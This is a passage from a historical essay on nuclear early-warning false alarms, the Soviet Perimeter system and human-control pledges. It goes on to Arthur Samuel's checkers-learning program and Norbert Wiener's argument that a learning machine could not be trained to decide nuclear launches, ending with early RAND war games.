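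Brown found the episode reassuring on the whole. He thought it had demonstrated a design "that places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes." The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger." Marshall Shulman, who advised the State Department on Soviet policy, told his colleagues that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

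### A chip that changed zeros to twos

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and more eighteen seconds later. The command's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. When the screens cleared, the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard. The screens then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory, and later the Pentagon's screens showed missiles launched from submarines.

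The fault was in a computer that sent out NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and changed some of the zeros to twos. The errors varied from one command post to another, and NORAD's officers had no display of what their computer was sending.

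Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different headquarters were seeing different attacks. The procedures still kept running for a while. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no danger, but the conference set off further precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours.

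NORAD then ran its computers in the same arrangement to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June, the computers showed the false attack again, and bomber crews restarted their engines. Engineers eventually blamed the chip, but Brown told Carter in July that they had been unable to make it fail again in tests. He warned that an unrelated fault might cause another false alert.

Besides replacing a part, NORAD gave its test messages a different format from real warnings, added error checks, and installed a display of everything it sent. The Strategic Air Command changed its controller's instructions, which had required him only to react. Under most conditions, he now had to use his judgement, comparing NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

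Hart and Goldwater did not think the United States had been close to nuclear war, but they were less sure how the same officers would have coped if a real attack had followed stray data. Checklists help people under extreme pressure, but the senators doubted that anyone could write one for every situation. They also wanted the responsibility for judging whether an attack was under way to stay separate from the responsibility for responding to it, and a machine that did both jobs would remove that separation.

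GAO noted in 1985 testimony that NORAD had dealt with the known causes of false warnings but that "the false events have not stopped."

### Petrov and the reflected sunlight

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported several missiles rising from American launch sites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that received its data. Forden explains that the designers had positioned the satellites to view rising missiles against the blackness of space. That night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up, and the system registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

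Petrov had instructions to alert his superiors. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he reset the system, and when the alarms persisted he waited for other evidence. None came, and the alarms soon stopped. Forden estimates that the episode probably lasted less than ten minutes. Petrov said afterwards that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, since they would do little damage. According to UPI, he also said that his superiors reprimanded and reassigned him.

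Petrov was right, but his reasoning depended on an assumption about how the United States would attack. If the reflections had looked like hundreds of missiles, by the same reasoning he would have concluded that the attack was real. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might then have launched by mistake. But Petrov did not control the missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. Forden suggests they may not have wanted to start a war because of a warning from a new system.

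Forden also describes an alarm after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Its path looked to Russian radar operators like the path of an American missile sent to blind their radars. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the case that connects the president with his military advisers. Russian satellites were still monitoring the American missile fields, and Forden infers that they must have shown Yeltsin that no massive attack was coming.

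### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter because its leaders feared that an American strike might kill them and destroy their central command before they could order retaliation. According to the National Security Archive, the system could begin a "semi-automatic" strike if certain conditions held, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch special command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

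On this account, the command rockets passed orders to the missiles automatically, but a person had to fire the rockets. Perimeter was therefore not a doomsday machine in Kahn's sense. Still, the officers would have had little information and perhaps only minutes to decide. The public record does not show how free they were to refuse, which is the most important question about Perimeter.

Writers disagree about how reassuring the crew's presence is. The National Security Archive compares the system with the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* and suggests that it may have minimised the human safeguards on which American officials relied. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command, was uneasy about leaving launch orders to so few people with so much automation, according to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. The system may have been operating as late as the early 1990s. In 2012 the Archive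 thought that only declassification by the Russian authorities could clarify the system's history.

None of these accounts, American or Soviet, describes a learning machine in the launch decision. The American system checked satellite readings against earlier Soviet launches, but no account describes it revising its own rules as a result. Much about Perimeter is still secret, so the public record cannot rule out a learning component, but it gives no reason to believe there was one.

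### What governments have promised

Recent official statements reserve the decision for people. The 2022 American Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month an American defence law made it national policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

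These commitments rule out a machine that launches on its own authority, but they do not forbid machines that detect an attack, estimate its size or recommend a reply. The 2022 promise is the broadest because it also covers the information that reaches the president. Even so, a government could keep a person at every stage but give that person very little room to disagree with the machine, as with the controller who had to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack.

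## How did a learning machine of 1959 learn?

Arthur Samuel's program played checkers, or draughts, on an IBM 704 computer. He worked on it for years in his spare time and demonstrated an early version on television in February 1956. In July 1959, five months before Wiener's lecture in Chicago, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that 8 or 10 hours of play were enough for such a program to learn to play better than its author. The program started with the rules of the game and an incomplete list of features that might matter, such as control of the centre of the board. Samuel did not specify how much each feature mattered, or whether having more of it was good or bad.

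Samuel chose a game because it left out many of the complications of real problems, and he preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. His method suited one task at a time, so anyone who wanted to apply it to something else, including war, would have had to write a new program with a new list of features. A randomly connected network trained by reward and punishment might eventually have learned many different tasks, but he thought practical devices of that kind were a long way off.

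### Looking ahead and rating positions

Checkers, like Shannon's chess, has far too many possible games for a computer to examine them all. Samuel estimated that a machine considering three billion moves a second would need about 10<sup>21</sup> centuries. His program looked a few moves ahead, rated the positions it could reach, and worked backwards from those ratings to choose a move.

Samuel's checkers program normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting both players' moves. If a capture was coming, it looked further, sometimes to twenty moves, because rating a position halfway through an exchange of pieces would be misleading. Samuel usually kept the time for each move to about half a minute.

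The program rated each move by the worst position that the opponent's reply could lead to. Suppose one move allows two replies, leading to positions rated 10 and −5, and another allows replies leading to 3 and 2. A sensible opponent would answer the first move with the reply that leads to −5 and the second with the reply that leads to 2. The second move is therefore better, even though only the first could lead to a 10, because reaching the 10 would require the opponent's co-operation. The program repeated this reasoning at every step from the furthest positions back to the present one, a procedure known as minimax.

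The program calculated each rating by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. A feature was a number that compared the two sides, such as how many more squares one side could move to than the other. The program used 16 features at a time, from a list of 38. Samuel had based many of these loosely on expert players' ideas and had found others more or less by accident.

He treated the advantage in pieces separately, fixing its weight himself so that having more pieces than the opponent always improved the rating. The program could not change this however much it played. If he had reversed the weight's sign, he wrote, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them. He in effect called the sign one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. The program could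 learn to carry out that instruction better, but it could not discover through practice that the instruction was wrong.

### Remembering positions

Samuel tried two methods of learning. In the simpler one, which he called rote learning, the program stored positions from its games with their ratings. Each rating took account of the next three moves. If the program looked three moves ahead in a later game and reached a stored position, it could use that position's rating and so, in effect, search six moves ahead. It then stored the new rating, which might extend the search further in another game.

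Storing positions worked badly at first because the program didn't distinguish a quick win from a slow one. A player with two kings against one can nearly always win. Once the program had stored all those positions as wins, it rated every move equally and could go on playing without finishing the game. Samuel fixed this by making the program shrink a position's rating slightly toward zero for each move between that position and the current one. The program then chose quick wins over slow ones and slow losses over quick ones.

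The program eventually had about 53,000 positions stored on tape. It played very good openings and recognised most winning and losing endings well in advance, but its middle game improved little. Samuel thought it would need at least twenty times as many positions to do much better there. He rated it a better-than-average novice, "but definitely not an expert."

### Learning the weights

The other method changed the program's weights so that it could apply its experience to positions that had not come up before. Samuel had the program play against a copy of itself, a technique now called self-play. One player, Alpha, changed its weights during the game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed.

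Alpha rated each position on the board and saved the rating. On its next turn, it looked ahead from the new position and compared the result with the saved rating. If the new figure was higher, the earlier rating had probably been too low, so the features that had counted in Alpha's favour deserved more weight and those that had counted against it less. If the new figure was lower, the adjustment was reversed. The program kept a running record of how well each feature had agreed with these corrections, and set the weights from that record. A feature that repeatedly ranked last was moved to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced by another.

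Alpha was therefore correcting one rating with another from the same formula. Samuel noticed that a program learning this way might settle on a feature that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Its ratings would then agree perfectly but have nothing to do with good play. He relied on the fixed piece advantage to prevent this.

When a game ended, a neutral part of the program judged which player had won or was ahead. If it was Alpha, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If it was Beta, Alpha received a black mark, and after three of these the program usually set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel made this drastic change to get Alpha out of dead ends, where small changes to the weights would not help but a very different set might be much better. The comparisons within each game changed the weights, and the results determined whether Beta copied them, although some later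 summaries, including the University of Texas at Austin's *Samuel's Checkers Program*, describe the program as rewarding or punishing the weights according to who won.

In the first test, all 16 weights started equal. Alpha won three of its first seven games, and Samuel called the quality of play extremely poor. It won eleven of the next fourteen, then lost five of the last seven. Beta had been copying Alpha's improvements, so the late losses don't show that Alpha was getting worse. The people who played the machine were a better guide to its strength. Some fairly good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable" after about twenty games, and by the end of the series it was approaching better-than-average play.

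At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so that the program now treated a former advantage as a drawback, or the reverse. The program also tended to credit a spectacular move for a success that quieter earlier moves had made possible. Samuel changed the procedure and ran another 28 games, of which Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. He warned that these were too few to prove that the learning was stable.

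### How good was the program?

Samuel was not very difficult to beat, and in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, a 1967 follow-up, he admitted that he was "not a very good checker player". According to Wiener, Samuel could beat his program again after a little instruction and practice. Wiener put the learning time at 10 to 20 hours, longer than Samuel did, but both times were short. At half a minute a move, a typical game of 68 moves would last 34 minutes, so ten hours would be enough for only about 18 games.

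The program became famous for winning a single game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. According to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, it had by then played thousands of games against itself. IBM described Nealey at the time as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a correction by Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who later worked on Chinook, a much stronger program. Nealey did not become state champion until 1966, and no recognised master had ever won that title. Chinook's analysis showed that the game was a draw until Nealey moved the last piece guarding his back row, which gave the program a free king. The program later weakened its own back row, but Nealey missed his chance to draw and wrote afterwards that the machine had played a perfect ending.

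Nealey won the rematch, played by mail, with one win and five draws. Schaeffer reports that the program lost all eight games it played against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, the two players in the 1966 world championship. Samuel reported a slightly better result for a 1965 match with Hellman, in which the program lost four games by mail and drew one hurried game in person. Schaeffer and Samuel may have been describing different occasions. In neither account did the program beat a world-class player, and Samuel wrote in 1967 that it still could not outplay the masters.

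Stronger claims about the program have circulated ever since. The Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel* describes the program's opponent as the fourth-ranked player in the nation, and the University of Texas at Austin page credits the program with championship-level play. When Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's main scientific funding agency why it had refused him a grant for checkers research, the man began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

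Wiener was also too optimistic. He thought a little more work on endings might bring the program close to master level, but no program held the human world championship until Chinook did in 1994. His wider argument, though, depended only on a machine being able to beat the person who made it, using weights that person had not chosen, and Samuel's program did this.

### Wiener's three weights

In *God and Golem*, Wiener illustrated learning with only three features: command of the board, mobility and the number of pieces. A designer might weight them 9:4:4, but could just as well choose 10:3:2. The table compares two possible moves under each of Wiener's weightings, using feature values invented for illustration.

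| Move | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Rating at 9:4:4 | Rating at 10:3:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 21 | 18 |

With the weights at 9:4:4, move B rates 9 + 8 + 4 = 21 and move A rates 18, so the machine plays B. With the weights at 10:3:2, in the same position and under the same rules, B rates 10 + 6 + 2 = 18 and A rates 20, so the machine plays A.

A machine that never changed its weights would choose B every time this position came up. Wiener compared this to chess by mail, in which a skilled player soon forms a picture of an opponent's character from the moves alone. A machine with fixed weights would seem to have a rigid character, and an opponent who had beaten it once could always beat it again with the same trick.

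In his account, the machine learns between games. It goes through the record of past games and rates the weightings instead of the moves. If strong command of the board had appeared mainly in games it won, and mobility and extra pieces about equally in wins and losses, the machine would shift its weightings towards 10:3:2 and play A the next time it faced this choice.

Wiener's sketch is simpler than Samuel's program, which adjusted its weights in the middle of games, but Wiener's leaves more for the machine to learn. His machine could learn that pieces mattered less than its designer had thought, a possibility Samuel had ruled out in his program.

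### Perfect play and real opponents

Wiener contrasted this kind of learning with von Neumann's theory of games, which describes perfect play. In ticktacktoe, a player can consider every possibility and work out the best move against the opponent's best reply. No player could do this in checkers. Researchers at the University of Alberta solved the game in 2007, after dozens of computers had worked on it for most of the time since 1989.

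Wiener doubted that perfect play was the right aim against an opponent with limits of his own. Admiral Nelson knew from earlier battles that the navies of continental Europe were less experienced than the British fleet, so he could take risks that would have been foolish against an equal. Wiener argued that if Nelson had assumed the enemy would always make the best possible move, the fight would have been long, indecisive and possibly lost. Napoleon, campaigning in Italy, exploited the Austrian general Wurmser's rigid thinking. Like good chess players, both commanders were playing against a particular opponent whose record they had studied.

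Samuel's program matches this description only in part. For the few moves it could see ahead, it assumed the opponent would make the best reply, much as von Neumann's player would. When it played its own copy, it learned nothing about anyone else's habits. An opponent's bad play could even mislead it by improving its position for reasons unrelated to its own moves. Samuel therefore made unexpected gains change the weights less than unexpected setbacks did. Napoleon could exploit Wurmser's weaknesses, but a program that drew general lessons from playing someone like Wurmser might do badly against someone like Nelson.

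### What the method needs

Wiener thought that a game-playing machine could take over any task with a "clear-cut, objective criterion of merit". Checkers has one, because the rules settle who has won. Samuel stopped unfinished games after 70 moves and had the program judge who was ahead, but he could have let them continue to a definite result. Wiener's example of a game without such a criterion was the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules. Winning has no meaning in such a game, so no machine could learn to win it.

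The rules also have to stay the same, or old experience loses its value. One of Samuel's conditions for a suitable problem was that its rules be definite and known, and he remarked that many economically important problems did not meet it. Experience can go out of date even when the rules are fixed. Wiener pointed out that old chess games become less useful as players develop new theory, and that a learner has to decide how much weight to give past experience.

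A learning machine also needs many completed games. A few dozen were enough to make Samuel's program a decent amateur, but not to show that its learning was stable. Stronger programs needed far more. TD-Gammon, which could compete with professional backgammon players in 1992, had learned from about 300,000 games against itself in a month, according to IBM.

Finally, losing must do little or no harm. Neither Samuel nor Wiener listed this condition, probably because nobody playing checkers would think of it. But the method depended on it, since Alpha improved partly by trying weights that turned out to be bad. Alpha lost 12 of its first 28 games. Those losses used some computer time, and the program could then start a new game.

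## Why could such a machine not be trained on real nuclear war?

A machine could not learn to fight nuclear wars by losing one and then fighting another. Wiener argued in 1960 that it would need more real wars than humanity was likely to survive, and that the weapons would change before it had learned enough. In 1964 he added that nobody alive had the experience to teach it.

### How many wars would it need?

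Wiener wrote that enough experience to program the machine "would probably see humanity already wiped out", but he gave no figures. By Kahn's estimate of one or two hundred million immediate deaths in each all-out war, roughly fifteen to thirty wars would kill the three billion people then alive. Samuel's checkers program took about that many games to become a decent amateur, playing 28 in its first test.

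The division is crude because it leaves out famine and disease, which would lower the number of wars, and births between wars, which would raise it. But no plausible correction brings the number anywhere near the 300,000 games that TD-Gammon played.

Wiener pointed out that a chess player can study games between other people, and a machine could study other countries' wars in the same way rather than fight every war itself. This would spare its owners the harm its early mistakes would cause, but somebody would still have to fight the wars.

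A better objection to Wiener's argument is that a machine could learn from small nuclear wars. If each side used two or three bombs, the cities they hit would suffer a catastrophe, but humanity could survive many such wars. Wiener's argument doesn't rule out learning from them, but nobody has fought one of those either. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's early war games, takes up this point from Carol Cohn, who studied nuclear strategists up close in the 1980s. She found that their idea of limited nuclear war rested on mathematical models and on assumptions about calm leaders who know exactly which weapons the enemy has used against which targets. A machine trained on wars imagined this way would learn those assumptions.

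A launch machine would most need to learn how a small nuclear war grows into a large one. It would need examples of wars that had grown this way, and even a long series of small wars might not include any.

### Weapons that change faster than the lessons

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Choosing Strategies and Selecting Weapon Systems* (1964) says that until about the Second World War, military technology changed so little over a career that soldiers and statesmen could learn most of what they needed from their own experience and from history books. RAND's *Implications of Nuclear Weapons in Total War* (1957) similarly says that thoughtful students of war had no great difficulty adapting the lessons of the past, at least until nuclear weapons arrived. The American Conservative reports that Bernard Brodie, later one of the first nuclear strategists, reacted to the news of Hiroshima by exclaiming,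 "Everything that I have written is obsolete."

Nuclear forces kept changing. Suppose two countries had fought a nuclear war in 1950, soon after the first Soviet test in August 1949. They would have used bombers, and their leaders might have had hours between the first sighting and the first explosion. A machine trained on that war might well have learned to send up fighters and wait for the pilots' reports. By 1962, there would have been about fifteen minutes' warning of missiles that no fighter could catch, so following that lesson would have been harmful.

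This makes the first argument harder to answer. Countries could survive many nuclear wars if the wars were far enough apart for them to rebuild, but the longer the gaps, the more the weapons would change and the less useful the earlier wars would be as training.

Somebody would also have to judge which past wars were still relevant. Chess players face the same question about old games. Wiener thought that answering it required studying a much longer past than choosing a strategy did. A machine that had too few wars to learn a strategy from would fall even further short of the number it needed to learn how quickly strategies go out of date.

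The strength of this argument depends on how fast the conditions of war change. Frightened people probably misread unclear reports much the same way in every period, and Wiener observed that a shrewd chess theorist may do best to return to an older style of play. If governments stopped inventing new weapons, old experience would keep its value and the argument would fail, though the machine would still need too many wars to learn from.

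### Nobody to teach it

An expert can correct a learning machine, so it does not always have to find out for itself what works. In *God and Golem*, Wiener discussed machines for translating languages. He thought linguists could not yet write down complete rules for a successful translation. He suggested that an expert translator criticise the machine's work and set it exercises, as a schoolteacher does with pupils. He still wanted a trustworthy linguist to stay in the office, because even an unlikely error could do great harm if a policy depended on the translation.

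To train a launch machine this way, its designers would need an expert in nuclear war. Wiener said there were none, because an expert would need experience of a conflict in which both sides used atomic weapons. That definition excludes the Americans who planned and flew the attacks of 1945, since Japan had no atomic weapons. When U.S. News & World Report asked how anyone could program a computer for a kind of war that nobody had experienced, Wiener answered, "You can't completely", and added that people were trying to do it anyway.

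A physicist could teach a machine about blast, and a missile crew could teach it how long a launch takes. But neither could mark the decision to launch as right or wrong, because that depends on everything that would follow, including hunger, disease, the collapse of morale and the enemy's next move. Wiener wrote that people knew the effects of nuclear war "only by conjecture".

He suspected that the conjectures would be too hopeful. If a nuclear war would destroy both sides, generals, admirals and missile companies would lose much of their purpose, so those who guessed that the damage would be low could pass for patriots. He named nobody, and this is closer to an accusation than to evidence. At least one analyst, Jim Lipp of RAND, reacted differently. He calculated that a hydrogen bomb, then still theoretical, would at best kill nearly two million people if used in Europe. According to *Moral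 Choices Without Moral Language*, the idea nearly made him vomit, and he asked to leave the project.

Wiener's suspicion does point to a real weakness. A reader can notice when a translator has taught a machine the wrong word, but nobody could discover a wrong guess about the aftermath of a nuclear war until the war had happened.

### What the anti-aircraft predictor had

Wiener had worked on a military machine that had plenty of experience to draw on. In September 1940, while German aircraft were bombing Britain, he wrote to offer his services to Vannevar Bush, who was in charge of American war research. Najafi and Galison (2003), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, describe the "anti-aircraft predictor" he worked on over the next few years, a computing device to help gunners on the ground by calculating where an enemy aircraft would be a few moments later.

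The operator kept the crosshairs on the aircraft while the predictor worked out where it was likely to go and pointed the gun there. The gun fired, the aircraft moved, and the operator adjusted the crosshairs. Quiet Babylon's *AA Guns and the Birth of Cybernetics* describes this loop and quotes Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman's biography of Wiener, which calls the flight path "highly irregular but not purely capricious." A pilot under fire could swerve but not stop in mid-air, so his path up to that moment limited where he could go next.

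Suppose an aircraft covers 100 metres in one second and 100 in the next. The simplest prediction is that it will cover another 100 in the third. If it covers only 90, the machine can measure the 10-metre error one second after making the prediction. An hour of tracking would supply 3,600 such corrections, and the next raid would bring more. A bad prediction would usually waste a shell. Wiener's mathematics was more elaborate, but it needed the same kind of data.

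Father Dubarle had offered gun-aiming machines as a small example of what his governing machine might do on a large scale. A launch machine would have a harder task, because it would have to predict how governments would behave in circumstances that no government had ever faced. It could test its most important predictions only during a nuclear war, when the results would come too late to be much use.

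### Hiroshima, weapons tests and ordinary wars

Nobody could give the machine a record of real nuclear wars, but its designers might have tried to assemble something similar from other events.

The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed about 200,000 people and are the only cases of nuclear weapons used in war. They are evidence of what one bomb does to one city, including the fire and radiation sickness, but not of what happens when the other side can hit back or when hundreds of cities need help at once. A learning machine that counted victory as success could also draw the terrible lesson that using the bomb works, because a surrender followed within days and there was no retaliation.

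Scientists can repeat weapons tests to measure how blast weakens with distance and how wind carries fallout, and crews can practise firing missiles without warheads. But a weapons test involves no enemy and no populated city. Prager and Kaptanoglu (2022) argue that nobody can work out exactly what a nuclear war would do, even through well-understood causes such as blast, fire and fallout. They think people know still less about how many would die if power grids and hospitals failed, or if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight and crops did not grow.

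Ordinary wars do contain enemies, so a machine might have learned from their records how commanders react to surprise, or which opponents are rigid, as Napoleon learned about Wurmser. But a nuclear war might be over before either side had learned anything. According to the 1957 RAND paper, bombers carrying ordinary explosives needed a long time to achieve decisive results, and meanwhile they had to fight for command of the air. Each side could therefore see what was working and change its methods during the war.

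Trainers could also use the crises in which nuclear powers came close to war and drew back. Our World in Data's *Nuclear weapons* gives a timeline of these close calls. They come nearest to what a launch machine would face, since real leaders were deciding with real weapons at hand. But none of them ended in nuclear war. A machine could compare well-handled crises with badly handled ones only if somebody could tell which were which, and people disagree about that. Alain Enthoven, an economist who advised McNamara at the Pentagon, thought that Khrushchev was so belligerent in 1961 partly because the Americans felt weak, and that they felt weak because they had overestimated Soviet forces. Someone else could look at the same months and conclude that the Americans had not built enough weapons. If the trainers could not agree on what had caused a crisis, they could not tell the machine what to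 learn from it.

### Sixty false alarms

There have been many false alarms and their outcomes are known, so they might seem more promising as training data. As a made-up example, suppose a warning system has produced 60 alarms, all of them false. Assume the alarms are independent and each has the same probability *p* of being genuine. The chance that all 60 are false is then (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>.

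If *p*, the chance that an alarm is genuine, were large, a run of 60 false alarms would be very unlikely. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit on *p* at the value that would produce such a run only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup>, or about 0.049. A well-known short cut, dividing 3 by the number of alarms, gives 3/60, or 5 per cent. So with 95 per cent confidence, no more than about one alarm in twenty is genuine.

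If a war by mistake would be 99 times as bad as the harm from waiting, an alarm of this kind, on its own, falls far short of the 99 per cent threshold for launching.

A launch machine can also fail by missing a real attack, and the 60 alarms cannot be used to estimate how often it would do so, because there have been no attacks. Let *m* be the probability of missing an attack. The chance of seeing no misses in no attacks is (1 − *m*)<sup>0</sup>, which equals 1 whatever *m* is. A system that would miss every attack would therefore have the same record as one that would miss none. With 6,000 false alarms, the upper limit on *p* would fall to 0.05 per cent, but *m* could still be anything from 0 to 1.

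A learning machine scored on these 60 alarms could get every one right by never firing, but its owners wanted a machine that would fire in a real attack.

Satellite records of earlier Soviet launches give engineers some evidence of how well the sensors detect a single missile. But a real attack would be much larger, and its planners might have spent years working out how to evade the sensors.

The assumptions behind the 5 per cent estimate are also doubtful. The two false alarms of June 1980 came from the same fault, so they were not independent, and NORAD's repairs partly changed the system that produced later alarms. Other alarms had different causes, such as the moon. An estimate that treats all these alarms as alike is hard to trust, and even harder to apply to a new alarm unlike any of them.

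### Generals, analysts and machines

No general had fought a nuclear war either, so it is unclear why lacking such experience should rule out a machine but not a person.

Civilian strategists had already used this argument against officers. Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, who wrote a book about Kahn, says in a passage quoted by The American Conservative that when officers objected that he was not equipped to speak on military affairs, he would ask them how many thermonuclear wars they had fought. He made the argument more carefully in 1965, when he wrote that nuclear war was so far from experience, despite Hiroshima and Nagasaki, that it was hard to reason about from history, and that many ideas about it therefore had to be abstract. Wilson's *Military Wisdom and Nuclear Weapons* cites this as the justification for the theoretical approach that Kahn and other civilians took.

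Enthoven took the same side inside the government. He had worked at RAND before going to the Pentagon in 1961. He told the Naval War College that there was "no sensible alternative in the nuclear age" to cold analysis of strategy. Time's *Defense*, a profile of him at 32, describes generals losing their tempers when he applied such analysis to their policies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963) complained that many people had come to the nuclear debate "long on words and short on knowledge."

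Looking back in the American Heritage interview *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, Enthoven said that experience could even mislead. His example was the B-70, a bomber the Air Force wanted because it would fly higher, faster and farther than the last one. Air Force generals had learned over their careers that this was how to improve a bomber. But enemy missiles could destroy the B-70s on their few bases, and speed in the air would not prevent that. The Air Force replied that the bombers could take off on a warning and come back if it was false. Enthoven's side answered that they would have to take off on every warning because they were vulnerable on the ground. The Air Force eventually lost the argument.

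The B-70 example supports the use of analysis, but it was a favourable case because analysts could count or estimate the bases and the missiles needed to destroy them. When to launch is a different kind of question, and Kahn's retort does not show that analysts had better evidence about it than generals did, since neither group had fought a nuclear war. Enthoven's answer to poor data was partly to look for better data and partly to buy insurance, such as an extra missile factory that the government expected never to use. That is sensible advice for someone with years to plan, but it is of little use to a president with fifteen minutes.

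The fact that everyone is equally ignorant about nuclear war also doesn't show who should decide. Kahn used this shared ignorance to justify a role for civilian theorists. Prager and Kaptanoglu, who call everyone an "arm-chair" general when it comes to nuclear war, use it to defend the right of ordinary citizens to take part in the debate. An advocate of automation could use it to justify a role for a computer.

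The lack of real nuclear wars to learn from would limit a learning machine more than it limits people. Without games to learn from, a machine like Samuel's keeps its starting weights, which are either arbitrary or its designers' guesses. It would then be an automaton, and its owners would gain nothing from its ability to learn. People who have never seen a nuclear war still know what a city is, what hunger does and how often equipment breaks. Petrov had no earlier attack to compare with the warning on his screen, but he used such general knowledge to doubt it. This knowledge can mislead people, and it can harden into habit, as it did among the generals who wanted the B-70, but the machine would have had even less to go on.

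Wiener thought people were much better than the computers of 1964 at handling ideas that were still vague, or, as he told U.S. News & World Report, data that "haven't yet jelled". Programs since trained on enormous amounts of human writing handle vague ideas far better than those computers did, so this part of his case has weakened.

A person can also refuse an order. In *God and Golem*, Wiener described the kind of leader who is delighted to replace his subordinates with machines, because a machine is efficient and never talks back. An officer who has no idea how a nuclear war would go may hesitate because of that uncertainty, and ask for another report or decline to pass on the order. Such doubt is justified when nobody knows enough to be sure that launching is right, and a machine does not have it unless its designers have found a way to build it in. Those who wanted a threat that nobody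 could take back saw the officer's hesitation as a weakness that a machine would cure.

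## What did the war games that would replace experience assume?

Wiener expected a launch machine to learn from war games because there were no nuclear wars for it to study. It would have had many games to learn from. An article on whether such games were valid (U.S. Naval Institute, 1966) cited a 1963 RAND estimate that about 200 organisations were involved in them.

In some games officers pushed markers across a map, and in others a computer simulated a bombing campaign without human players. Either way, somebody had to decide beforehand what a bomb would do, how often equipment would fail and what the enemy wanted. Training a machine on the games would have built in those assumptions as if they were facts.

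### Maps, computers and role-playing

In a map exercise, officers commanded the two sides, and each move was an order to a ship, squadron or division. An umpire decided the result. A "rigid" umpire looked it up in tables, often with dice, while a "free" umpire used his own judgement. Rigid rules made a game easier to repeat, but free umpiring was quicker and could allow for circumstances that no table covered. Afterwards the staff wrote a report, which was usually the only record of the game. *Fundamentals of War Gaming* (McHugh, 1966), a handbook for Naval War College students, covers rigid umpiring, computer games and these reports.

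The Air Battle Model had no players once it was running. Adams described it in *Developments in Air Targeting*, a 1958 article in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. Analysts gave a computer lists of each side's bases, aircraft, defences and targets, together with both sides' plans of attack. The computer then simulated about three days of war in steps of perhaps fifteen minutes. In each step it moved the American aircraft, worked out how many the Soviet defences had shot down, sent up new groups, placed the bombs and calculated the damage. Then it did the same for the Soviet side.

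The computer settled the details by chance, using what is called the Monte Carlo method. If the analysts had given a missile site a 30 per cent chance of hitting a bomber, the computer drew a random number between 0 and 1 and counted the bomber as lost if the number was below 0.3. The computer recorded every bomb that fell, and Adams worried that it produced results much faster than anyone could review them.

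In a political game, people played the roles of governments. In September 1961, less than a month after the Berlin Wall went up, officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House spent four days playing out a crisis over the city. The Hoover Institution's archive entry for *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) describes two teams of about four players each, four moves, and free adjudication.

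### RAND's two Cold War games

RAND developed two political games in the mid-1950s and called both of them the Cold War Game. The political scientist John Emery compares them in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*.

Olaf Helmer and his colleagues in RAND's mathematical division designed the first of these war games, hoping to test strategies for the Cold War. The players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, use underground groups to start strikes or overthrow governments, acquire foreign bases, and fight with conventional or atomic weapons. Written rules fixed what each action did, and the players tracked the game on pegboards over two weeks. Helmer wanted expert judgement to shape the game's design but not its play, and he compared the human player to an "analogue computer".

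A small table listed the losses from a hydrogen-bomb attack. If the attacker had not been hit that year and the target had not been hit the year before, the target lost 50 per cent of its capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its forces. Otherwise it lost 30, 15 and 15 per cent. A third line, for "all cases", listed losses of 60, 40 and 30 per cent, though Emery doesn't say when players used it. If a country was attacked more than once in a year, only the largest loss counted. Read literally, these rules meant that no country could lose more than 40 per cent of its people in a year.

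The players used nuclear weapons readily. In one early round, the United States and the Soviet Union began with hydrogen bombs, and the third player, a "synthetic Middle East", then occupied them both. The final round covered about two years of imagined time and ended when atomic war broke out.

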